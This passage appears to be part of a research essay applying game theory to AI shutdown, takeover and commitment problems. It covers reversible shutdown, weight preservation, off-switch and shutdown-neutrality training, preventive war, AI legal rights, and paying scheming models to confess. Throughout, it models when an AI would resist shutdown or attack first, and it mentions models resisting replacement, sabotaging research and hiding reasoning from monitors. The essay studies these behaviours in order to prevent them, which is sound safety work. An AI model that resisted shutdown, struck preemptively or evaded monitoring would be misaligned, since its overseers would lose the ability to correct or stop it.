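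This measure can fail if it also makes service less valuable. If the same restrictions lowered the value of service from 60 to 35, the tipping probability would fall back to 50 per cent. If they lowered it below 30, the AI would attack even if it expected no strike from its overseers. Overseers should therefore start by restricting access that the AI does not need for its work.

Badly timed security controls can also encourage the attack they are meant to prevent. Schelling warned that a weapon too vulnerable to survive an attack gives its owner a reason to use it early. An AI that learns of new controls arriving next month has a similar reason to act early, because its chance of success will never again be as good. It is safer to install the controls before the system is capable enough to exploit their absence.

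### Making shutdown reversible

An AI has less reason to resist a shutdown if it expects to run again, because that expectation raises its payoff from waiting while the overseers strike. In the example, this payoff is zero. If it rose to 5, the AI's tipping probability would be 67 per cent. If it rose above 10, the AI would do better to accept shutdown than to fight, even if it were certain that shutdown was coming.

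The length of the interruption matters to an AI that values early rewards more than late ones. The table extends Saklakov's example of the patient AI that faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, on the assumption that discounting continues while the AI is off.

| Length of each shutdown | Value of staying in service, in steps of reward | Takeover cost below which the AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
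| 10 steps | 91 | 8 |
| 50 steps | 72 | 27 |
| 100 steps | 61 | 38 |
| Permanent | 50 | 49 |

However, overseers may use a reversible shutdown more often because a mistake does less harm. If they could restart a harmless system with little loss, a needless shutdown might be worth 95 to them instead of 80, and their tipping probability would fall from 2.8 to 0.7 per cent. If they began using 50-step shutdowns three times as often, service would be worth only 46 steps to the AI, less than under the original 1 per cent risk of permanent deletion. Overseers who adopt reversible shutdown should therefore track how often they use it.

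Restarting a system does not undo retraining, so an AI that fears losing its goals gains nothing from a restart unless its overseers have kept the earlier version.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a company that keeps them can run the model again. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its stated reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

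Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked the company to standardise the interviews and to give more help to users who would miss a retiring model, and Anthropic did both.

The company went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model and that outside developers can request access. When the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company has not promised the same to other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to how many there are.

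In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) welcomed the promise, which went further than any he had seen from other AI companies, but he also wanted some continued access to old models. A reader commenting on the post suggested restarting them from time to time, which would do more to satisfy a wish for self-preservation. That seems right, since an AI can achieve nothing while its weights are only stored. In the example, if returning to service were worth 60 to the AI, a 10 per cent chance of it would be worth 6 and would raise the AI's tipping probability to 71 per cent. If the chance of return were above about 17 per cent, the AI would do better to accept shutdown than to fight. But an AI whose task had to be finished this week would gain nothing from being revived in ten years.

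A less obvious weakness of Anthropic's promise is that it makes no exception for a model that has tried to seize control, so it also protects an AI whose attempt fails. If the AI in the example would be stored whether it fought or not, fighting would be worth 15.4 and striking first 53, and its tipping probability would fall to 43 per cent. The tipping probability would be about 58 per cent if the AI also expected storage after peaceful service and valued that at the full 6. Preservation discourages an attack most if the AI would lose it by attacking.

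Under conditional preservation, overseers could wrongly accuse a harmless AI of attacking, and deleting a model that did attack would destroy evidence about why. They could instead keep a copy for research and rule out returning it to service. Overseers also have to keep stored weights secure, because a thief could run a dangerous model that had been switched off.

### Giving notice of replacement

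If overseers always announce routine replacements in advance, an AI that has received no notice has to fear only an emergency shutdown. Notice also gives the AI time to finish its work or hand it over. Explaining the reason for a replacement should also help, as it did in one of the shutdown experiments.

Advance notice shifts the danger to the period after the announcement. Suppose the patient AI in Saklakov's model has a 1 per cent chance per step of receiving notice, after which it has 30 steps left to run. Before the notice, its service is worth about 63 steps of reward, compared with 50 if there were no notice period. It would therefore attack only if a takeover meant giving up less than 36 steps of reward, down from 49. Once the notice arrives, its remaining service is worth only 26 steps, and it would be willing to give up as many as 73 to take over.

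Advance notice of replacement also takes away the overseers' advantage of surprise and gives the AI time to copy itself or recruit help. Overseers can limit this risk by removing any access that would help it escape before announcing the replacement. They should not promise notice in an emergency, when an AI may already be attacking.

### An AI that wants to be corrected

The measures so far take an AI's goals as given. Another approach is to design an AI that doesn't want to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either approve it or switch the robot off.

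*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, so Rob does better by giving Alice the chance to stop him.

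Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by waiting, before acting, for the person to decide whether to switch it off, if the person always makes the right decision. Waiting is strictly better if the action could be good or bad. The robot then lets the person switch it off, because that decision shows that the action would have been harmful.

Rob's incentive to ask weakens as he grows more confident. If he thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. He would then do better to book without asking if he had more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of mistaking Alice's yes for a no, or her no for a yes. In the first version, he could tolerate an error rate of about 31 per cent.

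Neth's main objection is that an AI might doubt whether it was learning people's real preferences. He adds that some AI systems might not value learning at all, for example if they gave special weight to the worst possible outcome and feared being misled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that humans make mistakes, and point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch.

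This objection is especially serious when both sides are afraid. The robot defers because a shutdown is good evidence that it was about to do harm. But frightened overseers may shut down a system on an alarm that is right only 15 per cent of the time. An AI that knew this would learn little from the shutdown and could reasonably conclude that it was a mistake.

Private information creates a similar problem. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the AI and the person each see only part of the situation, and even an AI that wants exactly what the person wants may have a reason to disable its switch. According to the paper, giving the person more information, or the AI less, may backfire. *The Veto Variable* adds that an AI able to learn people's wishes in some other way might disable the switch first and learn them afterwards.

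### An AI that does not care when it stops

Some researchers have instead tried to make an AI indifferent to shutdown. One early proposal adds a correction to the AI's goal so that the AI always values shutting down exactly as much as continuing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to change a goal so that the AI shuts down when asked and neither prevents nor causes the request.

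In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to have no preference between a short life and a long one, while still preferring to do well in whichever they get. An agent faces the same choice many times without remembering its earlier decisions, and it earns less for a length of life it has already chosen more often than the alternative. With two possible lengths and the penalty used for the simpler agents, an agent that chose the long life first would earn about 5 per cent less than the normal reward for choosing it again and about 5 per cent more for switching. Since it cannot remember what it chose, its best plan is to choose at random.

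A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests whether the training carries over to a new problem, in which two small language models could give up some of their score to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Model | Average chance of paying to delay shutdown, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% |

In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, the same training reduced attempts to influence a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent. These are real improvements, but 47 per cent is still very high. The tests also used short written problems in which shutdown had no real consequences.

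The main objection to this approach is that it makes an AI less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and lets it collect extra coins. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Cullen and colleagues accept that they are not measuring usefulness in the ordinary sense, since they compare an agent only with others whose lives are equally long. Thornley, who proposed the method, argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense because they would act like people who were certain they could not affect when they died. The team has not yet tested this claim.

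A second worry is that making an AI reliably neutral may be as hard as giving it the right goals. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier because the condition is simple and trainers can easily observe which length of life an agent chose. A neutral AI might also create other systems that resist shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* replies that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral AI would not sacrifice anything to hide attempts to build other kinds of systems, so people could probably notice and stop those attempts.

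Neutrality would remove an AI's fear of shutdown, but a neutral AI might still attack if taking over would let it achieve more at each step, because it would gain however long it lasted. Its overseers would therefore still need to protect their computers and off switches.

### Keeping the power to stop the system

The measures differ in how they affect the AI's stake (what it would lose by accepting shutdown) and the overseers' ability to shut it down.

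| Measure | AI's stake in resisting | Overseers' power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Less access, several protected off switches | Unchanged, or higher if service suffers | Stronger |
| Reversible shutdown | Lower if restarts are likely and prompt | Unchanged if overseers alone decide on the restart |
| Stored weights | Lower if revival is likely | Unchanged while the weights are secure |
| Notice of replacement | Lower if the AI can finish its work | Weaker unless overseers remove risky access first |
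| Training for deference or neutrality | Lower if the training holds | Unchanged, but risky to rely on alone |
| Copies beyond the overseers' reach | Lower | Lost |
| An off switch the AI can block | Lower | Lost when most needed |

A legal right not to be deleted could be similar to storing the AI's weights, if the law still allowed overseers to switch the system off. A right to keep running would be much more like giving the AI copies of itself beyond the overseers' reach.

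The first and third measures work well together. In the example, better security reduces the AI's payoff from fighting a shutdown to 5. Accepting the shutdown is worth 6, because the AI keeps a 10 per cent chance of revival that it would lose by fighting. An AI that believed the offer would then accept a shutdown even if it were sure one was coming, and it would still prefer service, worth 60, to an unprovoked attack, worth 30. The overseers might still shut down a harmless system by mistake, but the AI would have no reason to strike first to prevent that.

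## Promises, trade and rights as ways to make restraint believable

The offer of revival in the last example works only if the AI believes it. Its overseers make the offer while they need the AI to stay calm, but they would have to honour it after the shutdown, when the AI can no longer help or harm them. An AI that reasons strategically will ask what they would gain by breaking their word then, and they will ask the same about any promise the AI makes. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would like fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

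### Why two rational sides might fight at all

Goldstein uses the bargaining model, a standard theory of why wars happen, to analyse the problem. In the model, two sides dispute a stock of resources, and war would destroy part of it, so some division is always better for both than fighting. Suppose the stock is worth 1, a war would destroy a fifth of it, and the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to its overseers, so both prefer any division that gives the AI between 0.24 and 0.44.

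One further explanation for war is that the sides disagree about who would win. If fighting would destroy a fifth of a stock worth 1, and each side believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, fighting seems worth 0.52 to each. No division of the stock can give both sides that much. Bargaining fails once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent.

Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely between people and AI systems. Old rivals can judge their chances from earlier wars, but people and AI systems have never fought one. A model's test scores can't be converted into a chance of winning, and the fighting might take place mostly on computer networks. People who see AI systems as docile tools may put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. In the example, they would then reject every division acceptable to an AI that rated its own chance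 above 25 per cent. Both sides also have a reason to bluff about their abilities, and the bluffs are hard to expose because nobody can measure those abilities.

A lack of shared limits can make a conflict worse once it starts. Governments at war have sometimes spared cities, stopped at a river or left their nuclear weapons unused, because each expected the other to recognise the limit and observe it too. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein assigns each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the restrained side gets 0. By Schelling's general rule, each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to fight without limits.

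Goldstein's remedies include publishing a list of how much computing power the AI would lose for each attack on a human city, and setting aside a territory for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica. The territory would give them something to lose, but it might also put them out of their overseers' reach.

### When the AI is getting stronger

The hardest obstacle to a bargain is a change in relative strength. Goldstein describes it without figures, so the example here is invented. The two sides have one unit to divide today and another tomorrow. Each side loses 0.2 units if they fight, and whoever wins a war today takes both units. The overseers would win today with a probability of 0.8, so they can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 units from fighting now.

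Under peace, the overseers do best if the AI lets them have all of today's unit. Tomorrow the AI will be stronger. If its chance of winning is then *q*, it will accept no less than *q* − 0.2, which is what it could get by fighting. That leaves the overseers at most 1.2 − *q* tomorrow, so peace is worth at most 2.2 − *q* to them in total.

| AI's chance of winning tomorrow | Peace is worth | War today is worth | Overseers' best choice |
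|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Strike today |

In the last row, both sides could do better than war. The AI would get 0.2 from a war today and 0.7 from peace, so it would promise to take only 0.5 tomorrow, leaving the overseers with 1.5. But tomorrow the AI could get 0.7 by fighting, and nothing would make it keep its promise. The overseers foresee this, so they strike today.

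The overseers strike even though they know the AI's aims and strength exactly and do not expect it to attack now. Historians call this preventive war, as distinct from preemption, and telling the overseers that the AI is currently harmless does not prevent it. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The AI can foresee a preventive strike and try to attack first, so fear of a future attack can start a spiral now.

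The danger arises when a weak AI is about to become strong, and the weaker it is today, the less future strength it takes to provoke a strike. If the overseers' probability of winning today is 0.9, they strike once *q* is above 0.6. If it is only 0.7, they never gain by striking, even if the AI is certain to win tomorrow.

Goldstein expects AI systems to become stronger quickly and in jumps, partly because they can help improve one another. Gradual change leaves more room for bargaining, so he suggests slowing the growth in their abilities and limiting their use in AI research. In the example, a limit that kept *q* below 0.8 would be enough, provided the overseers trusted it to last.

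Some bargains change who is stronger. An AI that accepts an off switch is then less able to hold its overseers to their side of the deal. Countries face the same problem when they negotiate over high ground that would give its owner a military advantage. Overseers may therefore find it hard to get a protected off switch by agreement, which is another reason to install one before the AI has any power to bargain.

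### When talk is enough

A promise of peace is easy to make, and a hostile side has as much reason to make one as a peaceful side. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless prove that talk can prevent an arms race in their arming game, where each side knows only its own cost of arming. Before deciding whether to arm, each side announces that it is a "dove" or a "hawk".

Tough types would rather lie than admit to being tough, because admitting it would frighten the other side into arming. An arrangement in which tougher types say "hawk" and milder ones say "dove" therefore fails. Baliga and Sjöström's solution depends on having the fairly tough types, who care most about doing the same as the other side, say "hawk". The mildest types say "dove", and so do the most aggressive, who want to catch their opponent unprepared. If both sides say "hawk", they recognise each other as fairly tough and hold back.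 If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the mild types hold back and the aggressive ones arm.

This works because fear spreads through the fairly tough types. Once they identify themselves as hawks, a mild player who hears "dove" is probably dealing with another mild player and can hold back. Baliga and Sjöström show that as hostile types become very rare, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

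In the earlier example, where 5 per cent of players were hostile and everyone ended up striking, their equations show that talk lets both sides hold back in about 44 per cent of encounters. If only 0.1 per cent of players are hostile and the slope is the same, both sides can hold back in about 85 per cent. But with 5 per cent hostile, another 24 per cent of encounters end with an aggressive player striking a mild one that believed its promise. Overseers for whom a surprise takeover would be catastrophic could not accept that risk.

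Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot fix a faulty warning system and is useless when the first-strike advantage is so large that a side would attack anyway. Talk can also help a liar. In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, but Hitler never meant to keep the agreement.

If developers have trained an AI to say it is peaceful whatever its goals, its overseers cannot learn from that statement whether it is true. Overseers who want to learn an AI's goals by talking to it need to let it admit that it wants something they do not, without deleting it for saying so.

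### A right not to be deleted

Salib and Goldstein look to the law for a way to make restraint more believable than talk can. Penalties would not help in their default payoff table, where both sides attack for gain, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A contract not to attack each other would not help either, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to sue.

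Salib and Goldstein next consider a right not to be deleted or given new goals needlessly. Owners could still make the AI work for them nearly all the time, but they could no longer destroy it at will. The paper represents this by changing the payoffs for the case where the AI submits and its owners do not leave it alone. The AI's payoff is again listed first.

| | Overseers exploit the AI | Overseers leave it alone |
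|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Without the right, an AI that does not fight back gets nothing, and the overseers who attack it get 5,000. The right moves 1,500 of that to the AI. An AI that expects to be exploited now gets more by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000). The overseers also get more by exploiting an obedient AI (3,500) than by leaving it alone (3,000). So the AI works, the overseers exploit it, and neither side attacks.

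If a lone attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is no longer enough to satisfy both sides. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, and the overseers still need more than 3,000 to go on exploiting it. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the right is too fragile to rely on. Even when the right works, peace depends on the overseers treating the AI badly. If they became generous and left it alone, it would get the original 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by holding back.

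This conclusion depends on starting from a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone attack yields only 2,500, less than peace, the game is an assurance game, and a modest right can remove the AI's reason to strike out of fear. Suppose the right guarantees an obedient AI 1,100. The AI then does better by obeying, whether its overseers exploit it (1,100 rather than 1,000) or leave it alone (3,000 rather than 2,500). Overseers who know this will leave it alone, since exploiting it would give them only 1,400.

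The AI still has to believe that the right will last. Salib and Goldstein point out that its owners lose whatever the AI gains from it, so they will always be tempted to repeal it. Owners who expect the AI to grow stronger have a reason to repeal it soon. A promise to preserve a retired model's weights is easier to believe in this respect, because it leaves the owners free to use their computers for something else.

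### Contracts, property and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, although they are not human and pursue their own interests. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goal. At present, the AI's owner could take the computing time away, and a customer could refuse to pay.

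In a single sale that no court will enforce, the buyer does best to keep the money and the seller to keep the goods, whatever the other does. Each then gets a payoff of 1, though a completed sale would have given each 3. An enforceable contract lowers the payoff for cheating to 2, so both sides keep their word. The contract has to be small enough for a court to handle, so it can succeed where a general promise of peace cannot.

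Trade can earn each side more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, because trade can continue while an attack ends it. One sale gains each side only 3, but after 1,667 sales each has earned 5,001.

| | Overseers attack | Overseers keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Property rights are necessary because payment is worthless to an AI if anyone can confiscate it. The right to sue over deliberate harm matters because any offer from a customer who could legally destroy the AI would amount to a threat. Salib and Goldstein would withhold some other rights. A right to privacy could let an AI hide how strong it was becoming, and a right to copy or improve itself could upset the balance of power very quickly. Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation about voting rights.

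The payoffs leave out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. That is wrong if the AI discounts at a constant rate. The patient AI in Saklakov's example values each step at 99 per cent of the one before, so an endless series of sales worth 3 each is worth only 300 to it. Each sale would have to be worth more than 50 for endless trade to be better than taking 5,000 at once. The argument therefore needs either large gains from trade or an extremely patient AI.

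For trade to make restraint believable, it must also have no known end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. At the last sale, a side that attacks gives up a payoff of 3 to gain 5,000. The other side can foresee this and attack one sale earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier sale, back to the first. An AI with a fixed retirement date would be in this position unless its property could keep serving its goals after it stopped running.

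Even if trade is valuable enough, fear could still cause a war, because the last table is an assurance game. But with the rights in place, reassurance can prevent the war, which it could not do before. The two sides can tolerate more fear when trade is worth more. The tipping probability is 50 per cent if the total value of trade to each side is 6,000, and 90 per cent if it is 14,000.

Trade can also ease the problem of growing strength. In the two-period example, the overseers struck when the AI's chance of winning tomorrow was 0.9, because peace was worth 0.1 less to them than war. If trade tomorrow would bring them more than 0.1, and a war today would prevent that trade, they would keep the peace.

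Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to be dangerous. People could take everything such systems produced, so agreeing to share it would be better evidence of human intentions than a promise.

Some research on people links trade with peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. Peace also makes trade easier, so these findings do not show which causes which. A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence that trade can encourage peace. Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But those voters could read the news and check the share prices for themselves, whereas an AI may have no independent way to tell whether its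 trading partners are honest.

### Would rights make AI systems too powerful?

An AI with property could buy computers, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights will attack anyway, so granting it rights would at worst postpone the attack. The delay does harm only if the AI uses it to become so strong that it neither fears people nor gains from trading with them.

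To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight or invest in weapons, and it would have to report how it used its computing power. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much closer the violation had brought the AI to uncontrollable power, even if it had done no damage yet. Such penalties could deter an AI with rights because it would have money and contracts to lose. People could also prepare a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would probably hurt an AI more than it hurt them.

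The reply depends on the assumption that war is otherwise certain. If the two sides are in an assurance game and would probably have stayed at peace, any power the AI gains from its rights is a drawback and could even cause a war. In the two-period example, rights that raised the AI's chance of winning tomorrow from 0.7 to 0.9 would make the overseers strike today, unless they expected enough from trade to offset the added risk.

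### Would trade keep its value?

Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that people could still have something to sell to an AI that does everything better than they do. For example, Alice, a tax lawyer, earns 1,000 dollars an hour. Preparing her own tax return would take her half an hour, in which she could earn 500 dollars, so she pays Betty 300 dollars to do it, even though Betty takes twice as long.

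An AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers. If it was short of chips, any computing time it spent steering a repair robot would be lost to the search. People do not need AI chips to live, so employing them would use up little that the AI wanted. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might prefer to take it and let people starve.

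Comparative advantage shows that some trade between people and an AI can remain worthwhile, but not that it would be worth enough to the AI to keep the peace. The trade doesn't have to be worth more than everything the AI could seize, because, as Salib and Goldstein note, a war would also destroy resources and might fail. An assessor needs to know what the AI still buys from people and how easily it could do without it. If the AI is buying less, its tipping probability is probably falling too.

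### Who is responsible for an AI with rights?

Pope Leo XIV has warned that legal personhood for AI may obscure human responsibility. A company could let its AI sign a risky contract and then blame the AI when things went wrong. The victims could sue the AI, but it might own almost nothing.

Salib and Goldstein expect that laws holding only people accountable will fail once AI systems act without human oversight, and an AI that owns property can at least pay damages. Their proposal would still allow a legislature to make the developer pay for any harm the AI could not cover. That would meet much of the Pope's concern about responsibility and give the developer a reason to keep supervising the system.

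### Paying an AI to come forward

A company can bargain with AI without waiting for new laws. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose paying AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have no more than a 1 per cent chance of taking over. A more capable model is likely to replace such a system soon and will probably have different goals, so the system has few good alternatives to a deal.

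In return for payment, the AI might reveal its real aims, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws it had kept to itself. The company would pay a foundation whose trustees had a duty to serve the AI's interests, since the AI cannot enforce a contract. Most of the money would stay in trust until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the agreement. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless, such as a cause it cared about or computing time to work out what it wanted.

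The offer suits weak systems, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI values control of the future at 100 and thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of getting it, so keeping its aims secret is worth 1. If the company offers something worth 5, the AI should accept as long as it thinks payment is more than 20 per cent likely. An AI with a 40 per cent chance of taking over would refuse the same offer even if it were certain of being paid.

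Redwood Research regards the weakness of human promises as the main obstacle to trade with AIs. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* attributes the same view to Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), but describes the problem as easier to solve than either suggests. It gives more weight to other difficulties. A company has no authority to promise an AI a share of the distant future, and a government might object strongly to private negotiations with a hostile system. There may also be only a short time between when a deal becomes useful and when the AI is too strong to want one.

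The AI's own promises can also be hard to check. A company can quickly check whether an AI has stopped underperforming on an easily graded test, but it may take years to learn whether the AI has stopped considering a takeover. *A taxonomy of barriers* therefore favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon. One of its examples is a retired model that reviews its old work and shows where its copies conspired to sabotage research.

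Such a deal produces information more reliably than restraint. The information could calm overseers who had feared worse, but it could also alarm them. A copy of an AI that confesses gives overseers evidence against all the other copies, so it will want to know beforehand how they would respond. The overseers would need to promise some limit on their response, such as storing the model instead of deleting it.

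Payment can also encourage false confessions. Redwood Research warns that a harmless model might claim to be a schemer after reading about such deals, and suggests paying only models that were actually scheming and can help. *A taxonomy of barriers* notes another problem, which arises when a company could satisfy an AI's wishes for almost nothing. Making the AI earn the payment might then be wrong, but if the company simply gave the AI what it wanted, it would have nothing left to offer.

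### What each side can check

Overseers can copy an AI, study its internal workings and test it in thousands of invented situations. They can make the same offer to many copies, find the least that any of them will accept, and start again with copies that don't remember the earlier offers. The AI depends on its overseers for nearly everything it knows about them, and developers can even train a model on documents describing events that never happened.

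Negotiating is riskier for the AI than for its overseers. If it reveals a hidden goal and the talks fail, the overseers keep the information, while the AI will normally forget the conversation. Redwood Research says companies should promise compensation for this. A reader commenting on *Making deals with early schemers* suggested a space for private reasoning, so that an AI could consider an offer without revealing its hidden goal. The AI would need some proof that the space was private, and overseers who fear a plot may be reluctant to stop monitoring its reasoning.

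Fake offers make real ones harder to believe. Suppose overseers test an AI with nine fake deals for every genuine one, and the AI cannot tell them apart. An offer that would be worth 5 if genuine then has an expected value of only 0.5, less than the 1 the AI gets by keeping quiet, so the offer would have to be worth more than 10 for the AI to accept it. Overseers could avoid this by never staging an offer, while still staging threats as often as they need to.

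A company might also adopt an honesty password, a phrase it would use only when telling the AI the truth. The AI could trust the phrase only if the company never abused it and nobody else could copy it. *A taxonomy of barriers* warns that a developer could plant fake passwords in its model's training documents so that outsiders could not prove who they were. The developer might then be the only party able to make the model a believable offer.

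Overseers can make their promises more credible by giving up some control over whether they keep them. For example, a promise of payment is easier to trust if a foundation already holds the money, because the company can no longer change its mind. Public commitments also help, since a later model can learn from its training data whether the company honoured them. Redwood Research thinks people are so far building a good record with AI systems, and recommends adding to it with small deals that pay out immediately. Anthropic made a modest start by acting on two requests from a retiring model.

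An honest company benefits when a model can tell real documents from invented ones, because the model can then distinguish the company's real promises from those invented for tests. Present models are only moderately good at this, so they have reason to discount even sincere offers. Accounts of kept promises from many independent sources, such as the foundation's trustees, a court or a rival company, would be harder to fake than an announcement from the developer alone.
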